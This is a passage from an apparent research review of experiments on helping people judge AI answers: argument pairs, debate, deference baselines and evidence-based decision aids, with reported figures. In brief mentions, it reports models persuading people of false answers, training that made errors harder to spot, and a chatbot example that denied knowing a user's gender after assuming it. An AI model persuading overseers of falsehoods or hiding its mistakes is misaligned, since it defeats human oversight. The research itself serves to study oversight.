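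The effect seems to depend on what people already know. Among those who thought they could solve a problem given more time, accuracy was 64.0% with the two-sided explanation and 47.4% with the bare answer. Among those who said they knew the answer immediately, accuracy was 61.5% with the two-sided explanation and 80.0% with the bare answer. Perhaps the arguments led some people to doubt what they knew, but these subgroups are small.

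Other recent experiments with two-sided arguments use different comparisons. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) has GPT-4o argue for both "true" and "false", but compares this with consultancy rather than with a model explaining its own verdict. *Confirmation bias* (2025) found in an exploratory analysis that people did better with arguments than without them on the few questions where the model was wrong.

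### How readers chose between the two explanations

Si and colleagues also asked people to write down how they reached each judgment. Of those who saw both explanations, 41.8% compared their strength. One reader thought the supporting explanation was "trying too hard to make the claim true".

In another 26.9% of cases, both explanations pointed to the same answer, and readers adopted it. One false claim was that the only verified original sled from the film *Citizen Kane* had sold for over $100,000. ChatGPT's supporting explanation called the claim true, but readers noticed that both explanations mentioned more than one sled. Sometimes ChatGPT called a claim true when the researchers had asked for a refutation.

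Readers also caught errors of fact or logic, such as the argument that Neptune having 14 moons contradicts the claim that it has "more than 13". But people can catch such errors with only one explanation too. When people with a single explanation judged a claim correctly despite a wrong verdict, the most common reason (40.7%) was that the explanation contradicted itself. For instance, ChatGPT rejected a claim that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes had died in Massachusetts and been buried in New York, but then explained that he had died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and been buried in the Bronx.

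A well-made pair of explanations doesn't help readers tell which one is right. One false claim was that Joe Torre's 2,326 wins put him third among all baseball managers. ChatGPT's supporting explanation repeated that he was third, while the refuting one correctly put him fifth. Both cited Wikipedia, and some readers believed the wrong one. The pair had reduced the claim to one fact that was easy to look up, Torre's rank, but none of the five groups saw the passages along with both explanations.

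### Whether these cues survive with better models

If readers choose the stronger argument, showing them both explanations helps only to the extent that true arguments are more convincing than false ones. Experiments with single persuaders give some idea of the size of this advantage. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet chatted with people taking a quiz and argued for an assigned answer. People chose that answer 88.6% of the time when it was correct and 45.7% when it was not. With paid human persuaders, the figures were 85.1% and 35.4%. These gaps partly reflect what people already knew, because someone who would have answered correctly anyway counts as a success for a truthful persuader.

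In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by recording people's answers first and then having an adviser argue for the other answer. The questions were about science, logic and probability. In the last part of their final experiment, GPT-5 persuaded people 78% of the time when it argued for the true answer and 63% of the time when it argued for the false one, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Human advisers persuaded people 65% and 33% of the time, respectively. In an earlier experiment, which used questions people were very unsure about, GPT-4.5 was slightly more persuasive when arguing for false answers (82%) than for true ones (76%), although that difference could be chance.

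GPT-5 was better than the human advisers at defending both true and false answers, but its advantage was larger for the false ones. If this also holds when people see both arguments, readers who pick the stronger one will do worse as models improve. It may not hold completely, because these people heard only one side. A false argument that convinces someone on its own may look weaker next to the true one.

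Models might also stop making concessions that reveal their answer is false, but GPT-4.5 still made some. Jones and colleagues found that it struggled to defend some false answers consistently, and before the GPT-5 experiment they dropped the six questions on which the adviser had conceded most often. The 63% figure therefore excludes some of the falsehoods that are hardest to defend.

A model's concession is useful evidence when the model was told to argue the opposite, but people also trust agreement that doesn't make the advice more likely to be correct. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI system. Some saw separate assessments based on the car's photos and on its specifications. When these agreed, people followed the advice more often, even though the researchers had made it correct 75%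 of the time whether or not the assessments agreed. Seeing the assessments disagree made no difference to people's decisions. Two explanations written by the same model from the same passages can share a mistake, and readers may then believe it because the explanations agree.

Visible errors may become rarer too. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) measured how well a model's justification helps a reader tell whether its answer is right. They mostly used other language models as readers, after finding that these agreed moderately with 19 students on maths problems. Among the seven models compared, the more accurate ones tended to score worse, mainly because their wrong answers were harder to catch.

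Zhu and colleagues also followed one small model, Tulu 3.1, through its training. They looked at wrong answers to school maths problems that had fooled readers when shown without a justification. When readers also saw the justification, they caught 71.7% of these answers at one stage of training, but only 60.2% after the next stage, which trained the model to produce answers that raters prefer. The model was justifying answers it had chosen itself, so the result applies directly to single explanations. It is only weak evidence that fluent writing can hide the faults readers look for when they see a pair of explanations.

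The same study tried to make errors easier to see by rewriting justifications to point out where they conflicted with the model's other attempts. This helped consistently in maths, but not with factual questions. The difficulty was the same as with Joe Torre's ranking, where a disagreement showed what to check but not who was right. Readers did improve on factual questions when a stronger model checked each claim and marked the false ones.

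Giving readers the source material is another way to settle such disagreements. *Show me the evidence* (2026) describes a fact-checking experiment in which 208 people judged a model's answers with different combinations of explanations and evidence documents. According to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the explanations did not increase over-reliance, and participants often used the evidence to spot persuasive but misleading explanations. Si and colleagues also found that, among participants who had both passages and an explanation and overcame a wrong verdict, 63.5% relied on the passages. But when the verdict was wrong, people who had both judged only 43% of claims correctly, 11 percentage points less than people who had only the passages.

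## Judging when the model is known to be right most of the time

In Si and colleagues' experiment, ChatGPT judged 78% of the claims correctly, and none of the five groups of people did better. Someone who accepted every ChatGPT verdict without reading the explanations would have scored at least as well as each group.

The deference baseline is to accept the model's answer every time. Most debate experiments leave it out because they make each side equally likely to be correct, so a judge has no reason to favour either one in advance. But real users usually know that a model is right more often than wrong.

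Suppose a judge catches 60% of a model's errors and wrongly rejects 20% of its correct answers. The table shows how many of 100 two-option questions this judge would get right.

| Model gets right | Judge who always accepts | Judge who checks |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 70 |
| 75 | 75 | 75 |
| 90 | 90 | 78 |

The judge is equally perceptive in every row, but checking adds 20 correct answers in the first and costs 12 in the last. If the model is right on a share *p* of questions, and the judge catches a share *c* of its errors and rejects a share *r* of its correct answers, then checking beats accepting only when

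*c*(1 − *p*) > *rp*.

*c* has to be more than three times *r* for a model that is right 75% of the time, and more than nine times *r* for one that is right 90% of the time. Showing a judge a pair of arguments can therefore work better than showing a single explanation, as in the break-even calculation for fact-checking, and still do worse than using no judge. But a judge who always accepts the model's answer never catches an error, and catching errors is the purpose of supervising a model.

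### Adding both arguments to a conversation

*Confirmation bias* reports two experiments in which Gabriel Recchia and colleagues told participants that a model was usually right and compared the participants' accuracy with the model's. In the first, 192 people in the UK each answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The model, GPT-3.5, had answered three of each person's four questions correctly.

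People first said how likely they thought each answer was. They could then question the model freely, and one button put the original question to it directly. Afterwards they gave new probabilities. They were not allowed to search the web. Half of them could read an argument for each answer before the conversation, and were told that at least one of the two must contain a problem. People who had read both arguments could still ask the model for its own answer, so the arguments were an addition to ordinary chatbot use.

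Before talking to the model, people were right 55% of the time. Afterwards they were right 71% of the time, significantly less than the 75% they would have scored by always accepting its answers. People who had the arguments scored 73%, compared with 69% for those who didn't. The arguments showed no significant benefit in the researchers' planned tests, although only the group without them did significantly worse than the model.

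Each of the 192 people had one question that GPT-3.5 had answered wrongly, and 72 of them (38%) got it right. Their overall accuracy implies that they also rejected about 18% of its correct answers. At that rate, they would have had to catch 54% of its errors to match the model's accuracy. Even the 38% overstates how well they caught errors. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model switched to supporting the correct answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people got it to contradict itself, worked out the answer from several of its replies, or both.

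On the questions that GPT-3.5 had answered wrongly, people who saw the arguments were more accurate than people who didn't (*p* < 0.001). The researchers had not planned this analysis, and each group had only about 96 such questions. Overall, the groups differed by about 15 correct answers, so a gain of about 16 percentage points on these questions would account for the whole difference.

The arguments seem to have made people more cautious about the model in general. On average, someone who began 50% confident in the model's answer would have ended up 74% confident after reading both arguments, compared with 83% without them. The researchers had predicted that arguments would help people follow the model more selectively, moving towards its correct answers more than its wrong ones, but they found no significant effect of this kind. General caution can still raise accuracy where the model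 is wrong, because more people keep a correct first guess.

That caution worsened people's Brier scores. These scores penalise confidence in wrong answers and doubt about right ones, so lower is better. The score was 0.376 with the arguments and 0.329 without them. Since the model was right three quarters of the time, people who trusted it confidently did well on this measure.

### Twenty minutes of online research

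The second experiment replaced the argument pairs with a different kind of help. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks. The topics were similar, but the Lojban questions now asked for the better of two translations. For each question, people gave a probability, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, gave another, researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final one. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions. Half of the freelancers also got six questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

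One question was which of two Lojban translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" was better. The translations differed in a single word, *klaku* or *krixa*, and GPT-4 suggested looking up both words. This was more useful than many of its suggestions. For the questions GPT-4 had answered wrongly, experts thought that only about 40% of its suggestions would lead a non-expert in a helpful direction.

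People with the suggestions were right 73% of the time and people without them 74%, so neither group beat GPT-4's 75%. Among the first 67 people, those with suggestions did slightly worse, and the difference was statistically significant. The researchers offered the remaining 39 a bonus of $15 per correct answer, and the difference disappeared.

On average, online research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, with or without the bonus. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, people's tendency to look for and favour information that supports what they already believe. People who expected GPT-4 to be right may have taken any fact that matched part of its reasoning as support for its conclusion. But an unbiased person can also become more sure of a wrong answer if the search results happen to favour it, and the experiment can't separate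 the two explanations.

The researchers also had ten other freelancers do the same research without seeing GPT-4's answers, but did not assign them at random. They were right 73% of the time, about the same as everyone else, but their scores varied much more. Two got 43 and 42 questions right, more than any of the 106 people in the main experiment, while two others got 24 and 28. Seeing GPT-4's answers may have pulled people's scores towards GPT-4's own, helping the weakest and holding back the best, but ten people are too few to be sure.

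Showing a judge arguments for both answers without revealing the model's verdict might keep the verdict from influencing the judge, but only if the judge can't guess it. The researchers use "implicit consultancy" to mean the influence of an answer that a judge knows or expects the model to give. For example, someone checking whether a capable model is telling the truth about its own aims already knows what it will claim.

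### Why an earlier experiment looked better

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues reported that people who chatted with a language model answered more questions correctly than people or the model did alone. The questions came from exams in many subjects and from QuALITY, a reading comprehension dataset. The researchers suggested that people did well by cross-examining the model.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that, on the exam questions, people who asked more were right less often. People sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that ended in a correct answer and 5.6 in those that ended in a wrong one. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. The researchers propose that people used their own knowledge when they had it and otherwise accepted the model's answer. This strategy can beat the deference baseline without any skill at judging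 arguments, but it will work less well as models learn more of what people know.

The message counts don't prove this, because harder questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more errors. On the reading questions, where people had also beaten the model, the number of messages made no difference.

### Asking people only when the model is unsure

If people help most when they have knowledge the model lacks, a system could accept the model's confident answers and ask people about the rest. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tried this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, the company's chatbot. A fact-checking model with web search judged 87.7% of them correctly. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the majority vote of people working without its help was right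 71.3%.

The researchers then compared different kinds of help on these difficult sentences, with about 72 people in each group. One group saw an argument pair of two full reports, each with search results, quoted evidence and reasoning. One report concluded that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. Compared with people who had no help, this group was no less accurate when the model's own verdict was wrong, but no more accurate when it was right. Some people may have ignored the reports.

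A single report with the model's verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the verdict was right and significantly lowered it when the verdict was wrong. Search results and quoted evidence, without any reasoning or verdict, helped most. People who saw only this evidence were 79.3% accurate when the model was right, compared with 71.3% for people without help, and 64.0% accurate when it was wrong, compared with 61.5%. They were also significantly more accurate overall than people who saw the argument pair.

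When several people with this evidence voted on the uncertain sentences and the system accepted the model's verdict on the others, overall accuracy was 91.3%, 3.6 points above the deference baseline. But in a later round, when the same pool of people had more practice, the evidence no longer helped, and a full report with the model's verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

### Lists of likely answers

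Researchers can show people a model's most likely answers instead of asking it to argue for two assigned ones. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) took questions on which GPT-5-mini had low confidence and showed people its two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation. On 122 of these questions, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% without help to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. It rose 17.4 points where the model was right and 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. People tended to choose the first answer listed even when the second was correct.

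Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, changed the design to avoid this. In their "Top-N" condition, people saw up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 in random order, each with a short reason but without Sonnet's confidence in it. Across the whole study, 416 people made 35,613 judgements on 3,957 questions from eight datasets. Some questions were about cultural facts, and others asked whether a household robot should refuse a task or whether a chatbot was being deceptive.

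Three people answered each question in each condition, and the researchers used their most common answer. The table compares these answers with Sonnet's. The two human figures for questions that Sonnet got right can be calculated from the other figures.

| Who answered | All questions | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet alone | 65.3% | 100% | 0% |
| People without help | 62.5% | 76.2% | 36.7% |
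| People with Top-N | 61.7% | 83.5% | 20.6% |

People with Top-N agreed with Sonnet more often both when it was right and when it was wrong. These two changes nearly cancelled out, so overall accuracy barely moved, but people became less useful as a check on Sonnet. Someone who could always tell whether to trust Sonnet or unaided people would be right on 78.0% of questions. With people who had Top-N, the maximum would be about 72%.

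Another kind of help had a similar effect. When Gemini divided questions into smaller parts and filled in most of the answers, accuracy on the questions Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

One dataset distorts the Top-N average. On 300 factual questions that people could look up, Top-N lowered accuracy by 26.3 points. Sonnet wrote the candidates without web search, but the Sonnet results in the table used it, so people may have seen poor candidates even for questions labeled "Sonnet right". Without this dataset, average accuracy with Top-N would have been about one point higher than with no help.

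### Why a list is not an argument pair

A list of likely answers may not include the correct one. This matters most for open questions, such as the name of a film director, where all three listed answers can be wrong. In experiments, a pair of arguments always includes one for the correct answer, because the researchers already know it.

People did badly even on two-option questions, where a list can easily contain both answers. Shi and colleagues looked at cases where Sonnet's top candidate was wrong but another candidate was correct. Among people who chose from the list, 11% picked the correct answer on a dataset about deception, and 16% did on one about which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred. The 16% figure is weaker evidence of poor judgement, because people didn't see the earlier conversation that the user had in mind.

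Sonnet's ranking was hidden, but the wording of its reasons could reveal it. In one conversation from the deception dataset, a user asked which statement about eating disorders fitted "my demographic trend". The chatbot chose "statistically less likely", which assumed that the user was male, and then denied having any information about the user's gender. All three people without help correctly called this deceptive. Sonnet's reason for the wrong answer was that the denial was truthful, while its reason for the correct answer began with the hedge "one could argue". Two of the three people with Top-N chose the wrong answer.

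A debater assigned to defend the correct answer would have had a reason to point out the contradiction. Sonnet only had to explain why an answer it judged unlikely was possible. In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, the model wasn't rewarded for winning either, but the researchers prompted it to argue for each answer.

The effect of Top-N is also less certain than the study's size suggests. Shi and colleagues collected the conditions in separate studies and have no record of assigning people to them at random. On the household-robot questions, 11 people made all the judgements without help and 21 made all those with Top-N, so a few unusually careful people could have made a large difference. The researchers also don't know who used the web. They therefore describe their comparisons as observational.

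The four experiments also compared their help with different things.

| Study | What people saw | Compared with | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recchia and colleagues | Argument pair and chat | Chat alone | No clear change | More accurate |
| Jain and colleagues | Argument pair with evidence | No help | No clear change | No clear change |
| Xu and colleagues | Two likeliest answers | No help | +17.4 points | +5.3 points, possibly chance |
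| Shi and colleagues | Up to three likeliest answers | No help | +7.3 points | −16.1 points |

The apparent conflict between the first and last rows may come partly from these comparisons. In Recchia and colleagues' experiment, everyone could ask the model for its answer, so there was already over-reliance that the arguments could reduce. In Shi and colleagues' study, people without help had no model to rely on, so any hint of Sonnet's opinion could only increase its influence. Si and colleagues' results fit this explanation. When ChatGPT was wrong, people did worse with a single explanation than with the claim alone, but they didn't do worse with the pair of explanations. A Top-N list might also have done better than a single explanation, but Shi and colleagues didn't test one.

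Sonnet 4.6 is also far stronger than GPT-3.5, and its mistakes are probably harder to notice. People could get GPT-3.5 to contradict itself by asking more questions, but people shown a Top-N list couldn't ask any. To measure how much the assigned arguments matter, researchers would need to have one model write both a list and an argument pair for the same questions and randomly assign people to see one or the other, which none of these four studies did.

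## Decision aids that list evidence for and against each option

Researchers showed people the case for more than one answer before language models could write convincing arguments. Their decision aids are mostly classifiers, programs that sort things such as reviews, houses or X-rays into a few categories. People usually see highlighted words or a list of features that count for or against each category, rather than written arguments. This evidence comes only from the classifier's own calculations, whereas a debater looks for anything that helps the assigned side. When the classifier is wrong, its evidence can be misleading for every option at once.

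### Explaining the two likeliest answers

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) compared explanations of a model's top answer with explanations of its top two answers. They recruited 1,626 online workers, and about 100 completed each version of each task. Some judged whether beer reviews or Amazon book reviews were positive or negative, and others answered LSAT questions. The researchers chose items so that the model's accuracy, 84% on the reviews and 65% on the LSAT, was about the same as an unaided person's.

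Everyone who had help saw the model's recommendation and its confidence. For reviews, the explanations were highlighted words or phrases. In one book review, the model wrongly recommended "positive" with 62.7% confidence. Someone who saw only the most positive sentence highlighted could easily stop reading there, but highlighting the most negative sentence as well gave them a reason to doubt the recommendation. For the LSAT, one of the researchers wrote a short argument for each answer. People who saw the arguments for the top two answers had something close to an argument pair, except that they knew which answer the model preferred.

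On the beer reviews, people were 82% accurate unaided and 89% accurate when they saw the model's recommendation and confidence, which was better than the model alone. When they also saw an explanation of the recommended answer, they were 88% accurate. None of the explanations significantly improved on showing the confidence alone in any task, and explaining two answers was not significantly better or worse than explaining one.

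The overall figures don't show a trade-off like the one in fact-checking. In a pilot with 150 people, explanations made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations, but the effect was smaller when the explanations covered both answers. In the main experiment, explaining only the recommended answer lowered accuracy on the beer reviews and the LSAT when the model was wrong. On the book reviews it raised accuracy by 5%, perhaps because most of the model's mistakes there were easy to spot.

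Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining both answers only when the model's confidence was below its median. People agreed less often with these uncertain recommendations, but they were no more accurate overall. One reason may be that the model was right on 18 of the 25 low-confidence reviews in each set. If people doubted all 25 equally, they would reject more correct recommendations than incorrect ones.

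### Miller's case against recommendations

Bansal and colleagues always told people which answer the model recommended. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes leaving the recommendation out. In his "evaluative AI", the person picks a possible answer and the system supplies evidence for and against it. The person can then test other answers before deciding. The system may rule out unlikely answers, but it doesn't have to identify the best of those that remain.

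Miller's example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. It narrows seven possible diagnoses to three, and the doctor chooses to look at basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. The tool lists the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for this diagnosis, and its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour as evidence against. The doctor can then ask for the same lists for melanoma.

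He gives two main reasons for this design. The first is that it gives people more control. An ordinary explanation defends the system's recommendation, so it does little to help a doctor who suspects something else test that suspicion. The second is that a recommendation can make people fixate on one answer.

The other reason is that the design fits how experts already think. Miller cites research by Klein and colleagues in which experts used intuition to narrow the possibilities to a few and then looked for evidence about each. He also cites Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists, in which those who fixated on their first idea did badly, but those who kept every option open did not do much better. The trainees who made the best decisions reached an early conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. This finding supports letting people choose which hypothesis to test, and it counts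 slightly against argument pairs, which require the judge to keep both answers open.

Miller admits that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and that weighing evidence probably takes more effort than accepting a recommendation. He intends the approach for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, when people have time to explore. He thinks recommendations may work better for decisions made in large numbers.

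### Measuring the weight of evidence

To test the idea, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, needed a way to calculate how strongly a feature supports each answer. They used the weight of evidence, which for a hypothesis *h* and a feature *x* is

woe(*h* | *x*) = log [ P(*x* | *h*) / P(*x* | not *h*) ].

The top of the fraction is how likely the feature is if the hypothesis is true, and the bottom is how likely it is if one of the other hypotheses is true. A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative weight counts against it.

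In an invented example, a third of houses have a high price. Of these, 60% are very well built, compared with 15% of other houses, so being very well built has a weight of ln(0.60/0.15), or about +1.39, for "high". 20% of high-priced houses are over 50 years old, compared with 50% of others, so being over 50 years old has a weight of ln(0.20/0.50), or about −0.92.

For an old, well-built house, the weights add up to +0.47, provided that the two features are independent both among high-priced houses and among the others. The odds of a high price were 1 to 2 before the evidence. A total weight of 0.47 multiplies them by 1.6, giving odds of 0.8 to 1, or a probability of 44%. The evidence supports "high", but the house is still more likely to be in one of the other price bands.

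If all the hypotheses start out equally likely, the classifier predicts the one with the largest total weight, so a person who sees every list can often work out the recommendation by adding up the evidence. People may also have good reasons to weigh some items differently from the classifier. Le and colleagues mention that a doctor should disregard dense hair in a picture of a skin lesion, even if the classifier gives it a large weight.

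### Better judgements of house prices

Le and colleagues asked 302 people to judge whether the prices of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, were low, medium or high. Everyone saw six features of each house, such as its age and location. One group also saw a classifier's predicted price band and the evidence about it. A second group saw the same evidence without being told which price band it was about. The third group saw the evidence about all three price bands but no prediction. The researchers chose the houses so that the classifier was wrong about six of them, and they didn't tell participants how often it was right.

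| What people saw | Agreed with wrong predictions | Disagreed with correct predictions | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its evidence | 73.9% | 17.8% | 0.290 |
| Evidence for the hidden prediction | 54.2% | 41.3% | 0.295 |
| Evidence for all three prices | 53.3% | 24.4% | 0.267 |

People who saw the evidence for all three prices had significantly better (lower) Brier scores than either of the other groups. They took about 18 minutes, no longer than the others. But their score was still worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always reporting 50% confidence in their chosen answer, so even the best group was overconfident. The evidence was often misleading, because the classifier was wrong about half the houses.

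Si and colleagues' fact-checking experiment left open whether an argument pair works by hiding the verdict or by adding the other side. The middle row helps separate the two effects. Here, hiding the prediction accounted for nearly all of the drop in over-reliance, from 73.9% to 54.2%, but it also made people reject many more correct predictions. Adding the evidence for the other prices hardly changed over-reliance but reversed most of that increase in rejections, presumably because people could compare the options. Written arguments might work differently, since people can usually tell which answer an argument supports.

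Another 95 people did the same task and explained their choices in writing. On most questions, those who saw evidence for all three prices mentioned the evidence more often than the other groups did. Some used it to recognise when the choice was close. One person noticed that "low" and "medium" had similar amounts of evidence for and against them, and chose "medium" because its evidence was more balanced.

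The lists could also be badly wrong. For one house, the classifier mistakenly favoured "medium", so all the evidence it listed about "medium" was favourable, and it listed strong evidence against "high", the correct answer. Everyone who saw the lists chose "medium".

### No gain in judging incomes

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no such improvement. 375 people in Germany estimated the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income. They saw 20 facts about each individual, such as age, education and whether the person worked part-time. The AI was a simple statistical model that correctly classified 15 of the 20 individuals in the experiment.

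The evidence came from SHAP, a method that divides a prediction into the contribution of each feature. People saw this evidence in bar charts and in text written by GPT-4o. Those in the "evaluative AI" group had to click one button to see the evidence for a high income and another for the evidence against it.

| Help | People | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 0.200 | 41 |
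| Recommendation | 77 | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 64 | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 81 | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request | 91 | 0.230 | 52 |

The differences in Brier score were not statistically significant. The model scored 0.178, and always answering 50% would have scored 0.25. All three groups given evidence were significantly slower than people who had no help or only a recommendation, although they didn't report finding the task more demanding.

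Only 57 of the 91 people who had to click for the evidence opened both sides every time. When Kornowicz asked people how they had made their estimates, those without AI mentioned an average of 3.1 facts about the individuals, while those with evidence on request mentioned 1.6. Seeing the evidence may have led people to rely on the model for some of their reasoning, which Miller hoped to prevent.

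### Why the two experiments differ

The results of Le and colleagues and of Kornowicz conflict less than they seem to. Le and colleagues compared evidence alone with a recommendation plus evidence. The same comparison in Kornowicz's experiment gives Brier scores of 0.185 and 0.201, which also favours evidence alone, though the difference could be due to chance. Kornowicz had planned the sample to detect a medium-sized effect, and Le and colleagues found a smaller one. The worst score in Kornowicz's experiment came from the group that had to click, which Le and colleagues did not test.

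The accuracy of the AI probably matters too. In the house-price experiment, showing all the evidence instead of a prediction reduced agreement with wrong predictions by 20.6 percentage points and increased disagreement with correct ones by 6.6 points. If those effects stayed the same for a classifier that was right on a share *p* of houses, the gains and losses would balance when

20.6(1 − *p*) = 6.6*p*,

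which gives *p* ≈ 0.76. The true break-even point may be lower, because someone who rejects a wrong price band can still choose another wrong one. Le and colleagues' classifier was right about half of the houses, so there were many errors to avoid. Kornowicz's model was right 75% of the time, close to the point where this calculation predicts no benefit.

The recommendations also contained different amounts of information. People judging houses saw a single price band, so evidence for the other bands could show that the choice was close. People judging incomes saw the model's estimated probability, which already showed how uncertain the prediction was. There were also only two possible answers, so evidence against a high income was evidence for a low one, and the lists could add less.

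Kornowicz points out that the income task also had a more objective answer, more than three times as many features, and a larger bonus for each judgement. Kornowicz added text because a pretest had found that people didn't understand bar charts like those in the house-price experiment. Clearer evidence or better pay seem unlikely to have made the lists less useful, but 20 features may have been too many to weigh in under a minute. Both experiments used members of the public, although Miller had experts in mind.

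### Explanations that anticipate a person's mistake

Other researchers have kept the recommendation but explained why it is better than the answer a person would probably choose. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people learn from such explanations. The researchers asked 628 people to choose the best of seven types of exercise for invented characters. An expert in kinesiology, the study of body movement, helped define the correct answers. The researchers also trained a model on other people's choices to predict which wrong answer was most tempting.

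One character, Natalie, is 62, retired and not very active. She wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and enjoys indoor group activities. An ordinary explanation of why the AI suggests pilates covers the exercise's intensity, benefits and social setting. The contrastive explanation begins with resistance training, which it describes as the choice many people would make. It then compares the two, with resistance training possibly better for building muscle and pilates better for flexibility. It leaves out points on which they don't differ.

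Participants answered five questions alone, then 14 with help, then five more alone. The simulated AI was right about 71% of the time. The table shows accuracy during the 14 questions and on the final five, adjusted for how well people did at the start. A dash means the paper gives no exact figure.

| Help on the 14 questions | Accuracy with help | Accuracy alone afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 32% |
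| Ordinary explanation | 58% | 39% |
| Contrast with the predicted choice | 56% | 47% |
| Contrast with a random choice | – | 41% |
| Contrast with the person's own choice, after answering | 57% | 43% |

People learned significantly more from contrasts with the predicted choice than from ordinary explanations, and were about equally accurate with either while they had help. The gain was 8 percentage points, or 0.4 of a question out of five. The researchers tested people immediately afterwards, so the gain may not last. People who scored high on a test of open-minded thinking learned more from these contrasts than those who scored low. The comparison with no help may overstate how well the AI groups did, because the researchers excluded people with very low accuracy from those groups only. This doesn't affect the comparison between the two kinds of explanation.

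The contrasts did not reduce over-reliance. When the AI was wrong, people followed it 58% of the time with either kind of explanation. The experiment made any improvement unlikely, because whenever the AI's suggestion was wrong, the predicted alternative was even worse, and the text always argued for the AI's suggestion. An argument pair, by contrast, includes the correct answer and argues for both options. Buçinca and colleagues' result therefore shows that a comparison can teach people about a task, but not whether an argument for the correct answer would have protected them from the AI's mistakes.

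### Tests with doctors

*Visual Evaluative AI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes a working version of Miller's skin-lesion example. The user uploads a picture, selects one of seven diagnoses and sees which visual features count for and against it. On 140 test images, the versions that produce this evidence were about as accurate as the image classifiers they were based on. The researchers did not test whether the tool helped doctors.

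Another study of skin diagnosis suggests that doctors may not need more explanation. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, from MIT's Institute for Medical Engineering and Science, describes experiments with members of the public and primary care providers. The public trusted explanations from language models whether they were right or wrong, and found vague ones more convincing. The doctors were not misled by wrong advice and did best with the prediction alone. But the public only had to tell melanoma from harmless moles, while the doctors had to suggest diagnoses for a range of diseases. The explanations also supported a single prediction, so the result shows only that a prediction without reasons is a strong alternative.

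Researchers at the University of Milano-Bicocca have tried replacing advice with one explanation for each possible outcome. *Never tell me the odds* (Cabitza, Natali and colleagues, 2024) calls this format "pro-hoc" explanation. In *From Oracular to Judicial* (Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues, 2025), eight spine surgeons and eight radiologists looked for fractures in 18 X-rays chosen for their difficulty. They first diagnosed each X-ray without help. They then saw two maps of it, one highlighting areas that supported "fracture" and the other highlighting areas that supported "no fracture", and could change their answer.

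In *How to Explain in XAI?*, Fregosi (2025) reports that experienced doctors became significantly more accurate, by about one standard deviation. Less experienced doctors became slightly more confident but not significantly more accurate, which the researchers think may be because comparing two explanations was too demanding. The study included only 16 doctors, so the difference between the groups is uncertain. Some of the improvement may also have come from looking at the X-ray a second time, since all the doctors saw the maps on their second look and no group took a second look without them. The study also doesn't show whether two maps work better than one recommendation.

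Fregosi has designed a larger trial to make that comparison, with at least 50 doctors and medical students. Each will judge ten cases adapted from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. For five cases, the AI will recommend one diagnosis and explain it, and will be right 80% of the time. For the other five, participants will see persuasive explanations for two diagnoses, one of them correct. Some participants will be told that one system produced both explanations, and others that two rival systems did, in case people trust disagreement between systems more than one system contradicting itself. Fregosi expects people to be more accurate with the single recommendation, but to feel more responsible for their decisions when choosing between two diagnoses.

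## Live debates between people, compared with a single adviser

In 2023, Michael and colleagues let judges make both sides defend what they had written, which no judge could do in the experiments described so far. Their experiment was the first in which debate helped people with the QuALITY reading questions, on which written argument pairs had failed a year earlier. Judges were right after 84% of debates and 74% of sessions with a single adviser, though the evidence for that difference is modest.

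### How the debates worked

The judge saw only the two debaters' arguments and verified quotes from the story, not the story itself. Anything else the debaters wrote about the story might be false. After simultaneous opening statements, the judge could comment, ask questions, state a probability for each answer, and then either end the debate or ask for another round. In each round a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of verified quotes. The judge saw the two speeches only when both were ready, because dishonest debaters often took longer.

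Michael and colleagues used only hard questions that every careful reader had answered correctly. They also left out questions that readers could answer from a sentence or two of the story, so that a single quote would rarely decide a debate.

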